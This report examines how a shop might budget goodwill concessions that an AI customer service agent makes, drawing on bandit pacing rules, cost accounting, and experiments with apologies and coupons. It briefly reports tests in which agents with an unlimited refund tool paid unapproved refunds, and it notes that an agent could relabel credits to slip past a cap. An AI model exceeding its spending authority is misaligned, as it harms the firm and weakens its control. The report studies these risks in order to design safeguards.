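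Excluding any type of payment from the cap gives the agent a way around it. An agent that has spent its $25 could label the next credit as a refund the firm owes, so the agent shouldn't choose the label. The program can accept a payment as owed when the order record contains a reason for it, such as a failed delivery or a return within the permitted period, and count all other payments toward the cap.

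Unclear cases are harder. Under Chen's rule of assuming the most expensive reading, the agent would count them against the cap and refuse them once the cap was reached. Some of those customers would have a legal right to the money, so it is safer for a person to decide these cases.

### What the agent does when the budget runs out

In *BAGEN* (2026), a study of whether AI agents are aware of their budgets, a run ends and counts as a failure if the agent exceeds its computing cap. Ending the run this way wouldn't work for concessions, because the customer still has a problem when the money runs out.

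Badanidiyuru and colleagues describe two ways to end spending. The first stops the process once the total has gone over the budget, so the last action can overshoot. The second allows only actions that can't break the limit. The two differ by at most the cost of one action, which matters little for the paper's results but more for a shop with small caps. With 30 cents left, the first method could still let through a $19.20 credit, so the shop should use the second.

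Their model also includes an action that earns nothing and uses up nothing except time. For a customer service agent, this is roughly equivalent to an apology, an explanation or a transfer to a colleague with a larger allowance. These may help the customer more than the model reflects.

An agent may give as much as the limit permits instead of transferring the case. *Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) tested agents on a request for an immediate $1,200 refund, which they should have referred to someone else without paying anything. Agents with direct access to a refund tool that had no limit did this in only 3 of 60 trials and paid a refund in 54. Dividing the work among specialised agents raised the number of correct responses to 57 of 60, although the tool would still have paid any amount they requested.

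With a $500 limit in the software between agent and tool, no refund above $500 went through. But an agent could still pay $500 that the customer hadn't asked for or agreed to accept in place of the $1,200, and the researchers counted that as a failure. To prevent this, the software would also need to check for the customer's recorded acceptance or a manager's approval. An aggregate cap likewise prevents an agent from overspending, but a customer who asks for $60 may still get an unrequested $25 and remain just as angry.

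### Pacing the budget

A shop that serves customers in order of arrival may have nothing left for a serious complaint late in the day. To make the money last, it can require a minimum benefit per unit of cost. Pillai (2026), in *Budget-Constrained Causal Bandits*, derived such a rule for online advertising, where the advertiser shows someone an ad only if

expected benefit ÷ cost > λ

The benefit excludes sales that would have happened without the ad. The threshold λ, known as a shadow price, is the return that the advertiser could get by spending the last of its budget on someone else. It should rise when the advertiser is spending too fast. Pillai divides the share of the budget left by the share of the time left, then divides the starting threshold by the result.

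Suppose the shop starts the day with a $2,000 budget and requires $1.50 of expected benefit for each dollar of cost. Halfway through the day, it has $500 left. That is a quarter of the budget for half of the day, so the ratio is 0.25 / 0.5, or 0.5, and the threshold doubles to $3. If the shop had $1,500 left instead, the ratio would be 1.5 and the threshold would fall to $1. Pillai's program also rejects any concession that costs more than the remaining budget, whatever its benefit.

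*Jointly Optimizing Debiased CTR and Uplift for Coupons Marketing* (2026) uses the same kind of test to choose a coupon's value. For each possible value, the system estimates how much the coupon would raise a user's chance of responding and divides that by the coupon's expected cost, which accounts for the chance that the user never redeems it. If even the highest ratio falls below the threshold, the user gets no coupon. A customer service agent under such a rule would no longer have a reason to offer everyone the full $25, because each offer would have to meet the threshold as well as fit under the cap.

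The starting threshold has to be about right. Pillai tested the method on records from a large randomised advertising trial, with invented costs because the records contained none. On a $5,000 budget, the chosen starting threshold led to an average of 43.9 sales. This fell to 22.6 with a threshold ten times lower, which spends the money too early, and to 17.4 with one ten times higher, which leaves too much unspent.

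Pacing also helps little if a firm can't predict how customers will respond. A simpler method that paced its spending but made no estimates for individual users produced 20.8 sales, against 19.9 for a similar one without pacing on the same budget. Pillai's method learns as it goes, but from purchases recorded soon after each ad. A customer who accepts an apology and a credit may not order again for six months, or might have placed that order anyway.

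Badanidiyuru and colleagues likewise assume that a program sees the reward after every action and that conditions don't change. Even then, learning takes a large budget. Their limit on how far the program falls short of the best possible result, as a share of that result, includes the term

√(m / B)

where m is the number of possible actions and B is the budget as a multiple of the largest single cost. With five types of concession, a $2,000 budget and a maximum of $25 for each concession, B is 80 and the term is 0.25. For a year of such days it is about 0.013. The full formula has other terms and factors, so these aren't forecasts, but one day's budget is clearly too small for a program to learn which concessions work.

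Pacing is open to objections even when the estimates are good. Two customers with the same complaint may get different offers because one wrote in the morning and the other in the afternoon. The rule also favours customers who threaten to leave, because a concession makes the most difference to someone who is about to go, and other customers may soon learn to make the same threat.

### What a wrong cost table does

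Some concessions please customers and cost next to nothing, but mathematical work on budgets tends to exclude them. *A New Benchmark for Online Learning with Budget-Balancing Constraints* (2025), which treats the case of a single budget, assumes that no reward exceeds a fixed multiple of its cost, so an action with no cost can have no reward. An upgrade to an empty hotel room violates that assumption if the hotel records the upgrade's cost as zero. The recorded cost is also wrong if the room turns out not to be empty.

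The most serious objection to an aggregate cap is that it relies on the listed costs being accurate. Suppose the shop's table lists an item at $5 that really costs $20. Under a $25 cap, the agent can give a customer five of them and spend $100. The cap stops customers from getting more by combining types of concession, but they can still get more by asking for the underpriced type. If the worst entry in the table understates the true cost by a factor of k, true spending can reach k times the cap. The cap doesn't limit a favour missing from the table at all, because its listed cost is in effect zero.

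This can happen even if the agent doesn't know the true cost. Customers ask for what they value, and the agent can easily satisfy them with an item that is worth $20 to them but uses only $5 of the allowance.

Insurance companies are a real example. Regulators set the capital an insurer must hold against a bond according to the bond's credit rating, so a riskier bond can require no more capital than a safer one with the same rating. Becker and Ivashina (2013), in *Reaching for Yield in the Bond Market*, found that among bonds with the same rating, insurers favoured those with higher yields and more risk. The tendency was stronger at insurers whose capital was closer to the required minimum. The bonds were riskier but did not perform better. If agents and customers respond in the same way, a tighter cap will push more of the concessions into the underpriced type.

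A firm can avoid overspending by listing concessions of uncertain cost at the top of their plausible range. If an item might cost anything from $5 to $20, the shop lists it at $20. The agent can then give only one, and true spending stays within the $25 cap. But the shop may turn down good offers as a result. If the item's true cost is $8, the agent could have given three for $24. Instead, it will tend to choose other concessions that may please the customer less.

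Another defence is a sub-limit, which restricts one type within the overall cap. If the agent may give only one of the $5 items per case, it has $20 left for types with accurate prices, and the most it can really spend is $40. The gift regulation sets a strict sub-limit for cash, which employees can't accept at all under the $20 rule.

Banks' main capital requirements weight each asset by its risk, much as a cost table weights each concession. Banks must also meet a cruder limit, the leverage ratio, which covers everything without those weights. *LEV20 Calculation*, part of the Basel Committee's international standards for bank regulation, describes this ratio as a "backstop". But a study by the committee found that it was the tightest capital requirement for 59% of banks in Europe and a quarter of those in the Americas, according to *Whose leverage ratio is it anyway?*, an article on the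 trade site Risk.net.

The same could happen in the shop. A limit of two concessions per customer, whatever they cost, would hold the cost of the underpriced item to $40 instead of $100. It would also prevent the shop from giving one customer the discount, express shipping and trial month, which together cost $24.50 and fit the budget. The shop can relax such limits for each type once it has settled enough concessions of that type to know what they really cost.

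## What credits, shipping, upgrades and trials cost the firm

Most costs in the shop's table depend on what the shop chooses to measure and on a guess about what customers would have done without the concession. The table lists the $30 store credit at $19.20, but the figure would be $30 if the shop counted the credit's face value, or $7.20 if it counted only the extra money it pays out.

### Four ways to measure a concession

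Face value is the price the shop puts on a concession, such as the $16 it normally charges for a month's membership. The value to the customer is the most she would pay for it. Cash cost is the extra money the shop pays to suppliers, carriers and others because it made the concession. The cost table uses a fourth measure, expected contribution forgone, which is the average amount by which a concession reduces the shop's contribution. Contribution is sales revenue minus the costs that vary with sales.

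In the table, the face values and the customer's valuations are made-up figures. The last two columns follow from the calculations further down.

| Concession | Face value | Value to this customer | Cash cost | Expected contribution forgone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 discount | $10.00 | $10.00 | $0.00 | $10.00 |
| $30 store credit | $30.00 | $20.00 | $7.20 | $19.20 |
| Express shipping | $15.00 | $18.00 | $9.00 | $9.00 |
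| Product upgrade | $60.00 | $25.00 | $3.00 | $11.00 |
| Trial month | $16.00 | $5.00 | $1.50 | $5.50 |
| All five | $131.00 | $78.00 | $20.70 | $54.70 |

The upgrade has the highest face value, express shipping has the highest cash cost, and the store credit reduces contribution the most. The $10 discount has no cash cost because the shop pays nobody, but it reduces contribution by more than express shipping does.

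A $25 cap would therefore allow very different concessions depending on which column it used. If it counted cash, all five concessions would fit with $4.30 to spare, and the agent could keep giving discounts without limit. If it counted face value, neither the credit nor the upgrade would ever fit, even though the upgrade costs the shop $11 and pleases the customer more than anything else on the list.

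Contribution forgone suits a cap that protects profit, which is the main purpose of a concession budget. Cash cost suits a department with a fixed sum to spend on carriers and suppliers. Face value suits a new shop with no sales history to estimate from, because anyone can check it and it usually overstates the cost, which keeps the budget cautious. It can understate the cost, however, if the shop charges customers less for delivery than it pays the carrier.

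A shop that worries about invented complaints could also limit the value a customer can gain from one, as the federal gift rules do for officials. The agent needs to know what each concession is worth to the customer to choose well among those that fit under the cap. Under the $25 cap, express shipping and the upgrade together cost the firm $20 and are worth $43 to this customer, while the credit and the trial month cost $24.70 and are worth $25. But customers have a reason to exaggerate what they want, so the shop would be unwise to base the cap itself on their answers.

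### Store credit and breakage

The cost of a store credit is

face value × share used × [share replacing full-price purchases + remaining share × variable cost ratio]

Suppose customers spend 80% of the credit that the shop issues. Half of that spending pays for goods they would have bought anyway at full price. Here the shop loses a whole dollar for each dollar of credit, since it would have supplied the same goods and collected the cash. The other half pays for goods that customers would not otherwise have bought, and the shop loses only what those goods cost it, 60 cents per dollar of price. For a $30 credit this gives

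30 × 0.8 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6) = $19.20

The cash cost of $7.20 counts only the extra goods, 30 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6.

If customers used every credit in full, the cost would rise to $24, and if they used half it would fall to $12. The cost also depends on the share of credit spent on things customers would otherwise have bought at full price, which is harder to observe because the receipt looks the same either way. The cost is $14.40 if every credit pays for an extra purchase and $24 if none does. For a shop that sells downloads, which cost almost nothing to supply, the range is about zero to $24, so the cost depends almost entirely on that share.

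Breakage is easier to find because public companies report it. In the year to September 28, 2025, Starbucks (2025) recorded $222.4 million of breakage revenue, which is money on stored-value cards that it expects customers never to spend. *Deferred Revenue*, a note in the same annual report, lists $15.2 billion of revenue from redemptions and breakage on cards and loyalty points, so breakage was about 1.5% of the total. If the shop assumed 1.5% breakage instead of 20%, its $30 credit would cost $23.64.

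Starbucks customers load the cards with their own money, often to pay for coffee, and in the US the balance never expires. A customer who gets a free credit that expires in 90 days is more likely to forget it. Airline points are a closer match, and IATA (2012), the airlines' trade association, cited reports that about 17% are never redeemed. At that rate the credit would cost $19.92. But points also go to people who hardly notice them, while a customer who has just argued for a credit may well remember to use it.

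It can also take a firm a long time to learn what share of its credits customers will use. Delta Air Lines says in *Revenue Recognition*, a note in the annual report it filed in February 2026, that customers have historically redeemed most new miles within two years. It uses statistical models to predict the rest, and warns that a change in its assumptions could materially affect revenue. A shop with no history could start by assuming that customers will use every credit, and so list the $30 credit at $24, then lower that figure as unused credits expire. A short expiry date would let the shop learn the share sooner, though a customer who finds that her apology credit has expired may complain again.

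### Express shipping

The shop pays its carrier $16 for an express parcel and $7 for a standard one, so free express shipping costs it an extra $9. This is the simplest entry in the table, but it is still an average. Suppose the extra charge is $6 for a nearby address and $18 for a distant one, and a quarter of all customers live far away:

0.75 × 6 + 0.25 × 18 = $9

Parcels sent to distant customers are more likely to arrive late. If half of the customers who complain about late delivery live far away, free express shipping costs the shop an average of $12 per concession. The shop should therefore calculate the ledger entry from the orders that received free express shipping, not from all its orders.

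Some customers might also have paid for express delivery. The shop charges $15 for it, so giving it away costs the shop $15 for each of these customers and $9 for each of the others. If 30% would have paid, the expected cost rises from $9 to $10.80. This matters less when an order is late, since few people would pay extra to make up for the shop's own delay.

### Upgrades and displaced sales

For an upgrade, the shop sends the customer a premium model in place of the standard one. It is discontinuing the premium model, so it has already paid for the stock and won't order more. Extra service for the better model costs $3. There is also a 20% chance that the shop would have sold that unit to somebody else, for $40 more contribution than it earns on the standard model:

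3 + 0.2 × 40 = $11

If the shop had to replace the unit, it would also need to include the difference between what the two models cost to buy.

The upgrade's expected cost depends on the assumed 20% chance that it displaces a sale. It costs $3 if it displaces no sale and $43 if it does. Airlines face this uncertainty on every flight, because a premium seat that is empty at take-off earns nothing. McKinsey's *Miles ahead*, an older guide to airline loyalty programmes, reports that in the consultants' experience 20% of award tickets bought with miles are for flights that leave full. The airline could probably have sold those seats. This figure happens to match the shop's assumption, but it is one consultancy's impression of one industry.

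*Are Auctions an Upgrade to Revenue Management?* (Marsh, Scott and Williams, 2025) uses nine months of pre-pandemic records, covering 62,481 flights, from a large North American airline that let economy passengers bid for premium seats or buy an upgrade at check-in. In its model, the cost of an upgrade is the extra service plus the opportunity cost. The paper calls the extra service the "peanut" cost and sets it at $5 in its simulations. The opportunity cost is the drop in what the airline can expect to earn from its remaining seats when it moves one passenger forward. The airline should accept the highest bids first and stop when the next bid is worth less than the seat.

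Under this rule, the cost of an upgrade depends on when the airline gives it and how many seats are left. At check-in the airline can no longer sell the seat to a new customer, so if nobody else wants to pay for an upgrade, the only cost is the snacks. Weeks earlier, the last premium seat on a busy route may be worth its full fare. A cost table with a single price for upgrades averages these cases, so an agent that gives most of its upgrades in busy periods will spend more than the table shows.

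Giving away an unsold premium seat can also displace a smaller sale, that of a paid upgrade. On the flights that Marsh and colleagues studied, the premium cabin was about 82% full at departure, but only 58% of its seats had sold at full price. Upgrades made up most of the difference. The average fare was $379 in premium and $184 in economy. Accepted upgrade bids averaged $97, and upgrades at check-in averaged $104.

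Suppose an agent gives away a premium seat that has a 10% chance of selling at the full fare and a 30% chance of going to another passenger for $104 at check-in. These chances are invented. If the airline can resell the economy seat that becomes free, a lost full-fare sale costs it $195, so the expected loss is

0.1 × 195 + 0.3 × 104 = $50.70

If nobody buys the economy seat, the loss is $69.10. Either amount is far above the cost of the peanuts.

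Customers' expectations can raise the cost further. During the study the airline began emailing passengers about the auction, which roughly doubled the number of bids. Premium revenue rose, but total revenue fell by $1.95 to $2.77 per available seat, depending on the period the researchers compared. They explain the fall with a model in which some travellers who would have bought a premium ticket buy economy instead and hope for a cheap upgrade. Revenue fell on business routes and rose on leisure routes, where the researchers expected fewer travellers to do this.

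*Welfare Consequences of Upgrades* (Fabrizi, 2025) found a more favourable result with data from another airline, where 16% of premium-cabin travellers had paid for an upgrade. In its simulations, the option to upgrade raised the airline's surplus by 2% per flight. But Fabrizi assumes that passengers don't expect an upgrade when they first buy a ticket, and that the airline takes upgrades into account when it sets fares. In Marsh and colleagues' model, some passengers plan for upgrades, and the team that sets fares ignores upgrades.

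An AI agent that gives out upgrades is probably closer to the second situation, because the firm's pricing system is unlikely to have data on the agent's offers. Both studies cover paid upgrades, so they can't show what free ones cost. A free upgrade brings in no fee to offset the loss, and if customers learn that complaining gets them one, they have even more reason to buy the cheaper product.

### The trial month

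A free month of the shop's membership costs $2 in service for a customer who would not have joined. For a customer who would have paid for that month, the shop would have had the service cost anyway, so it loses the whole $16 fee. With a 25% chance that the customer would have paid, the cost is

0.25 × 16 + 0.75 × 2 = $5.50

The calculation assumes that a paying customer skips one payment and still leaves when she otherwise would have. If she stays a month longer instead, the shop collects the fee later and loses little more than the $2. Some people join because of the trial, but its effect on later purchases belongs in a separate estimate.

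### How far the costs can move

The next table changes one assumption for each concession and leaves the others alone.

| Concession | Assumption varied | Range | Listed cost | Lowest and highest cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Store credit | Share used | 50% to 100% | $19.20 | $12.00 to $24.00 |
| Express shipping | Share going to distant addresses | 0% to 50% | $9.00 | $6.00 to $12.00 |
| Product upgrade | Chance of displacing a sale | 0% to 50% | $11.00 | $3.00 to $23.00 |
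| Trial month | Chance the customer would have paid | 0% to 50% | $5.50 | $2.00 to $9.00 |

The five concessions together could cost from $33 to $78, including the $10 discount, which needs no estimate. The discount, express shipping and trial month fit under the $25 cap at a listed total of $24.50, but they could cost as little as $18 or as much as $31. If the shop listed every concession at the top of its range, 8 of the 31 possible combinations would fit under the cap, down from 13.

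Credits can be more urgent to study than upgrades, even though the cost of a single upgrade has the widest range. If the agent gives 200 credits and five upgrades a month, the uncertainty in the monthly cost is $2,400 for credits and $100 for upgrades.

The errors may not cancel out, either, because a frequent buyer tends to use her credit, spend it on things she would have bought anyway and want the membership. Suppose she is certain to use a $30 credit, 90% of it replaces full-price purchases, and there is a 60% chance that she would have paid for the month. The credit then costs $28.80 and the trial $10.40, or $39.20 together. The cost table lists the pair at $24.70, and the program approves it. Frequent buyers also have more orders to complain about, so average costs over all customers are likely to be too low for the people who receive the concessions. The shop could list separate costs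 for frequent and occasional buyers if it has enough records of each.

### What the accounts already contain

Accountants already estimate some of these quantities. Under ASC 606, the US accounting standard for revenue from customers, a company records the amount it expects to be entitled to, which may be less than the contract price. Deloitte's *Step 3*, a guide to this part of the standard, explains that discounts, rebates, refunds, credits and price concessions make the amount "variable consideration", which the company must estimate. This applies even to concessions the contract doesn't mention, if the company's usual practice, published policies or specific statements give customers a valid reason to expect them. An agent that routinely takes $10 off late orders could therefore change how much revenue the shop records on other orders.

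Companies estimate the amount using either the expected value, which is the average of the possible amounts weighted by their probabilities, or the most likely amount. In 2010 the standard-setters proposed requiring the expected value in all cases. They later allowed both methods, partly because the expected value of an all-or-nothing bonus is an amount the company can never receive.

A cost table needs expected values. The shop's upgrade most likely displaces no sale and costs $3, but a hundred upgrades would cost about $1,100, not $300, because some would displace a sale. A shop can estimate the probabilities from its past settlements. RevenueHub's *Price Concessions in ASC 606* (2020) reports that the prosthetics company Hanger told the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) in 2020 that it used the expected value method and its experience with similar claims to estimate the gap between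 what it bills and what it will collect. That gap doesn't come from goodwill concessions, but a shop could apply the same method to them.

The accounting for vouchers and points depends on whether they give the customer what ASC 606 calls a material right. Deloitte interprets this as a significant discount on a later purchase, beyond what the company would offer a potential customer anyway. A customer with such a right is in effect paying in advance, so the company defers part of the revenue from the first sale until the customer uses the right or it expires. Without a material right, the voucher is a marketing offer, and the company accounts for it when the customer uses it.

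An example in RevenueHub's *Customer Options for Additional Goods or Services* (2016) shows the calculation. A vendor sells a product for $1,000 and includes a voucher for 40% off a later purchase. Everyone will get 15% off during the same period, so the voucher is really worth 25%. The vendor expects 80% of customers to use it and to buy $1,000 of goods on average:

1,000 × 0.25 × 0.8 = $200

The firm divides the $1,000 it received between the product and the voucher in proportion to their values of $1,000 and $200. It records $833 as revenue when it delivers the product and defers the other $167.

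The shop can borrow this method's estimate of the share of vouchers that customers use, and its rule that a discount anyone could get doesn't count. But the $200 is the voucher's selling value, and its cost to the vendor can be lower. Suppose the vendor pays $600 for goods that normally sell for $1,000, and half of the customers who use the voucher would have bought at 15% off anyway. Those customers pay $600 instead of $850, so the vendor loses $250 on each. The other half make an extra purchase at $600, which just covers the cost of the goods. If customers use 80% of the vouchers, the expected cost per voucher is 0.8 × 0.5 × $250, or $100, half the value in the accounts.

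Delta's frequent-flyer miles show the same difference on a large scale. At the end of 2025, Delta carried $9.26 billion of deferred revenue for its loyalty programme. It values miles by what passengers save by using them instead of cash to buy a ticket, and makes a deduction for miles it expects them never to use. This value is close to the true cost if the passenger would otherwise have bought the ticket. If the seat would have been empty, carrying the passenger costs Delta little more than fuel and food. Some airlines used to record only that smaller amount, as IATA described in 2012, but it is too low whenever the airline could have sold the seat. The shop's formula for credits falls between the two because it weights each possibility.

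The accounts can also leave out concessions that do cost money. Delta told the SEC in 2018 that elite status, whose benefits include waived fees, is not a material right, partly because Delta doesn't sell status separately. The airline therefore records no obligation for status, although passengers may otherwise have paid the waived fees. Companies may also ignore small items. According to RevenueHub, the payments company Evertec treats an option worth 5% or less of the contract as immaterial. On a $200 order, that policy would exclude the $5.50 trial month, even though an agent can give thousands of concessions of that size.

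Even the concessions that appear in the accounts are recorded in different places. A price cut for a dissatisfied customer lowers revenue, while an amount that a customer can't pay becomes a bad debt, which is an expense. Starbucks counts shipping in its product and distribution costs. A shop that did the same and looked only at revenue would miss the cost of free delivery, just as the flooring manufacturer missed the freight it had recorded with other transport costs.

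Displaced sales are the largest gap in the records, because a sale that never happened leaves no entry. Stock records can help with upgrades, since they show how often the premium model sold out. For credits and trials, the shop would have to compare customers who received one with similar customers who didn't.

### A common unit for federal loans

The US government had a similar problem with its loans and loan guarantees, and partly solved it by adopting a common unit. Before 1992 the federal budget recorded the cash that came in and went out each year. As House Budget Committee Democrats explain in *Budgeting and the Federal Credit Reform Act of 1990* (2022), this made direct loans look expensive when the government issued them and guarantees look cheap or even free, so Congress had an incentive to choose guarantees. A shop has a similar incentive to give store credit, which costs nothing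 on the day. The 1990 Act measures both loans and guarantees by the present value of all expected payments over the life of the loan, which agencies calculate with the interest rates on government debt and update every year. Critics would prefer market interest rates, which include a charge for risk, because they argue that taxpayers bear that risk. Defenders of the Act reply that this would count costs the government will never pay. In an example from the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Credit Programs* (2025), a $100 million loan earns the government $1.6 million by the Act's method but costs it $1.3 million at market rates. For the loans and guarantees that the government expects to issue in 2027, the Congressional Budget Office's *Estimates of the Cost of Federal Credit Programs in 2027* projects a saving of $15.3 billion by the Act's method and a cost of $51.9 billion at market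 value, from the same expected cash flows. The office considers the market-value estimates more comprehensive, but the budget still follows the Act.

The interest rate matters much less to the shop. At 10% a year, a credit that customers spend a year later costs $17.45 instead of $19.20, a smaller change than any in the table of ranges. Administrative costs, which the Act leaves out of its estimates, matter more. If a colleague earning $30 an hour spends ten minutes setting up the trial month, the trial's cost rises from $5.50 to $10.50.

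## What customer experiments say about goodwill and future revenue

The shop's $30 store credit costs it $19.20. A concession's cost is separate from what it earns later, even if a manager is right that the credit is an investment because the customer will order again. The shop can estimate the cost from its prices and records, but to find what the credit earns later, it needs to know what the same customer would have spent without it.

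Let V₁ be the contribution the shop earns from a customer over the next six months if it makes the concession, and V₀ the contribution if it doesn't, both before subtracting the concession's cost c. The concession pays for itself when

V₁ − V₀ > c

The shop never sees both V₁ and V₀ for the same customer. Comparing customers who got a credit with customers who didn't is misleading, because frequent buyers have more late orders to complain about and would have spent more anyway. If the shop decides at random which eligible customers get the credit, the two groups are alike on average, and the difference in what they later contribute estimates V₁ − V₀.

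### Customers who accept an offer

*The Perils of Proactive Churn Prevention Using Plan Recommendations* (Ascarza, Iyengar and Schleicher, 2016) describes an experiment with 64,147 customers of a South American mobile phone company. The company phoned 54,089 of them, chosen at random, and encouraged them to move to a more expensive plan that would have saved them money at their usual level of use. Anyone who agreed within a month got $15 of extra credit in each of the next three months. The other 10,058 customers got no call.

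The campaign increased churn, the share of customers who leave. Within three months, 10.0% of the customers the company phoned had left, compared with 6.4% of those who got no call. Counting only the 828 customers who accepted the offer would have made the campaign look successful, because 5.9% of them left. Among customers who turned the offer down, 10.1% left.

The extra credit had a face value of at most 828 × 3 × $15, or $37,260. After adjusting for each group's spending before the campaign, customers in the phoned group brought in $3.60 less per customer per month than the others. Over three months and 54,089 customers, that is about $584,000 in lost revenue, nearly all of it from people who never received a concession. Ascarza and colleagues suggest that the call reminded customers how much they were spending and how easy it was to switch.

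A sales call about a new plan differs from an apology for a late parcel, so the size of the loss is weak evidence about the effect of goodwill credits. But the experiment is a good reason to record which offers customers decline and track what those customers do next.

### Late rides at Uber and Via

The largest test of goodwill concessions took place at Uber in 2017. *Toward an Understanding of the Economics of Apologies* (Halperin, Ho and colleagues, 2019) reports the experiment, which followed 1.5 million riders in six large markets after a trip that arrived much later than Uber had estimated, usually by at least 10 to 15 minutes. An hour after the trip, riders got an email with a $5 coupon, an apology, both or neither, depending on their group. In one of the three versions of the apology, Uber said it was working hard to give riders arrival times they could count on.

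Average spending over the next seven days was as follows:

| Message after the late ride | Value of rides taken | Paid by riders after promotions |
|---|---|---|
| None | $46.60 | $45.42 |
| Coupon only | $47.22 | $45.74 |
| Apology only | $46.92 | $45.75 |
| Coupon and apology | $47.17 | $45.65 |

These differences are small, and the groups were not perfectly balanced. After adjusting for riders' past behaviour, Halperin and colleagues found that the coupon alone raised what riders paid by about 1.5% in the first week, while none of the apologies alone had a clear effect. By day 84 the estimate for the coupon alone was 0.8%, which could be due to chance.

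Halperin and colleagues conclude that coupons sent after a bad ride yield a positive return. However, they measured spending, and a ride company passes much of each fare to the driver. In the table, riders with a coupon took rides worth 62 cents more than riders with no message, and promotions paid for 30 cents of that. If the company keeps a quarter of each fare, it earns about 15 cents from the extra rides and loses about 15 cents per rider after paying for the promotions. With the adjusted estimate of 1.5%, the loss is about 6 cents. Later rides might make up for the loss, but the company can't tell from net spending alone.

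Repeated apologies did worse than a first one. When riders had a second or third late trip, Uber randomly chose which of them got another apology. A first apology with a coupon raised net spending by about 2% in the following week, and a second had no clear effect. Among riders with three late trips, those who got a third apology with a coupon spent less than those who got only two. Halperin and colleagues argue that customers treat an apology as a promise to do better, and that breaking this promise is worse than never making it.

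A smaller company, Via, ran a similar test by text message in New York that summer. Cohen, Fiszer and Kim (2021), in *Frustration-Based Promotions*, studied 3,982 riders who had waited over ten minutes longer than Via predicted or whose trip took more than twice as long as Google Maps estimated for a private car. Via gave each rider a $5 credit, a fare refund, an apology or nothing. Over the next four weeks, riders who got the credit spent about 12% more than those who got nothing. The refund had no clear effect, although it was worth slightly more, $5.62 on average. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a credit gives people a reason to come back and have a better ride, whereas a refund doesn't. The result applies only to refunds a company chooses to give, not to remedies it owes.

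The credit had a clear effect after a long wait for the car but not after a slow trip, which riders may have blamed on the traffic. It also had no clear effect on people who rarely used Via.

Customers who received Via's $5 credit had outspent the comparison group by more than $5 after 18 days. But when Cohen and colleagues subtracted the $5 from the credit group's spending, the group was not clearly ahead until the eighth week. A company that keeps 40 cents of each dollar spent needs $12.50 of extra spending to recover a $5 credit that the customer uses in full.

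The random assignment also went wrong in two ways. No riders were assigned to the no-compensation group during the first week, and for 28 days some riders who should have received a refund got a credit instead. Cohen and colleagues found a similar result when they used only the later data.

Both companies also found that a gift did less when nothing had gone wrong. In a test with 605 riders, Via sent some of them a $5 credit on the anniversary of their joining and saw no increase in spending. At Uber, $5 coupons sent at random times compared poorly with coupons sent after a late ride, although the random ones were also more expensive because riders could use them several times within a week. A complaint-handling agent therefore has a better case for giving credits than a sales agent does. However, customers who demand a credit may be less grateful for it, and neither experiment tested that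 because both companies contacted riders who hadn't asked for anything.

### An apology or cash

In an experiment on eBay's German site, customers were more likely to withdraw a bad review after an apology than after an offer of money. For *The Power of Apology*, Abeler, Calaki and colleagues (2009) worked with a seller that asked 632 customers to withdraw a neutral or negative review. Some customers got an apology with an explanation of what had gone wrong, and the others were offered €2.50 or €5 to do so. The review was withdrawn by 44.8% of customers who got the apology, 19.3% of those offered €2.50 and 22.9% of those offered €5.

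For every 100 unhappy customers, about 45 withdrew their reviews after an apology, which cost almost nothing, while about 23 did so when offered the larger payment, which cost about €115. But the emails that offered money contained no apology, and some customers may have seen them as an attempt to buy their silence. No group received only the request, so some of the 44.8% who withdrew their reviews after the apology might have done so if the seller had asked without apologizing.

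Abeler and colleagues didn't track whether these customers bought again. Withdrawing a review takes a few clicks, while staying with a company costs money each time, so an apology could easily affect one and not the other. The experiment is not a reason to value an apology at some number of dollars in future sales. (eBay had since stopped allowing buyers and sellers to cancel a review by agreement.)

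### Larger gestures and longer trials

Doubling the payment on eBay raised withdrawals by less than four percentage points, a difference that could be due to chance. Via got a similar result in Washington, DC, where Cohen and colleagues tested the $5 credit against half off the next ride, worth about $1.80 on average, among 948 riders. Both offers increased the number of rides, but the results were too close to show which worked better. With about 300 riders in each group, the $5 credit could still have been somewhat better, but it cost more than twice as much, so it would have to be much better to justify the extra cost.

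A free trial can also be too generous. A software company randomly gave new users 7, 14 or 30 days, and Yoganarasimhan, Barzegary and Pani (2021), in *Design and Evaluation of Optimal Free Trials*, found that the 7-day trial was best on average for winning customers, keeping them and making a profit. An earlier version of the paper, *Design and Evaluation of Personalized Free Trials*, estimated that giving everyone seven days would increase subscriptions by 5.59%. Users who stopped using the software well before the trial ended were less likely to subscribe, and a longer trial leaves more time for that to happen. The researchers ruled out another explanation, that longer trials do worse because people use the product for free when they would have paid.

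The shop's trial month costs $5.50 mainly because some customers would have paid for it. A one-week trial would cost less and might bring in more members. The experiment can't show whether the shop should offer trials at all, because every user in it got one.

### Which customers respond

Firms should base retention offers on how much an offer would reduce a customer's chance of leaving, which marketers call lift. Firms often target the customers they consider most likely to leave, but some of those customers will leave whatever the firm does, and others may leave because the firm contacted them. For example, a firm should give a $20 credit to a customer whose chance of leaving would fall from 20% to 5%, rather than to one who has a 60% chance of leaving with or without the credit.

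Ascarza tested this idea in a 2018 paper, *Retention Futility*, with data from two field experiments. According to the American Marketing Association's *Eva Ascarza Receives 2023 Weitz-Winer-O'Dell Award for Retention Futility*, choosing customers by their response to the offer instead of their risk of leaving reduced churn by 4.1 to 8.7 percentage points. Offers to the customers most likely to leave sometimes increased churn. This is a problem for a customer service agent, which can easily recognise a threat to leave but cannot tell from a chat whether a credit would change the customer's decision.

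The most extensive recent evidence comes from a telecommunications company in the Middle East that ran 140 promotional campaigns over about two years, nearly all by text message and each with a randomly chosen group that got no offer. Ebbes, Ascarza and Netzer (2026), in *Learning from Many Experiments*, analysed the records of about 584,000 customers to see how much prepaid credit they bought in the 30 days after an offer. Ten percent of the campaigns clearly raised that amount and 7.1% clearly lowered it. For the rest, the direction was uncertain.

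Offers increased spending among people who had barely used their phones in the previous month but reduced it among the heaviest users, who probably used the free minutes or credit in place of some they would have bought. The shop's frequent buyers pose the same problem. Customers responded less as offers accumulated, and their response took more than eight weeks without an offer to return close to its original level.

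Ebbes and colleagues then used their estimates to choose which customers to target. On held-out data, they estimated that their method would raise revenue by 1.1% over the company's own policy while sending offers to about half of eligible customers instead of 80%. Most of the improvement came from persistent differences between customers that their observed behaviour didn't explain. To find such differences, a shop would need to experiment repeatedly on the same people, and few people complain often enough for that.

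### How many customers a test needs

Even large companies struggle to measure the effect of a single offer. Ebbes and colleagues studied campaigns with an average of about 88,700 eligible customers. When they analysed each campaign on its own, about 2.5% had clearly positive effects and 2.5% clearly negative ones, which is what chance would produce if no campaign had any effect. They could identify more effects only by analysing all the campaigns together.

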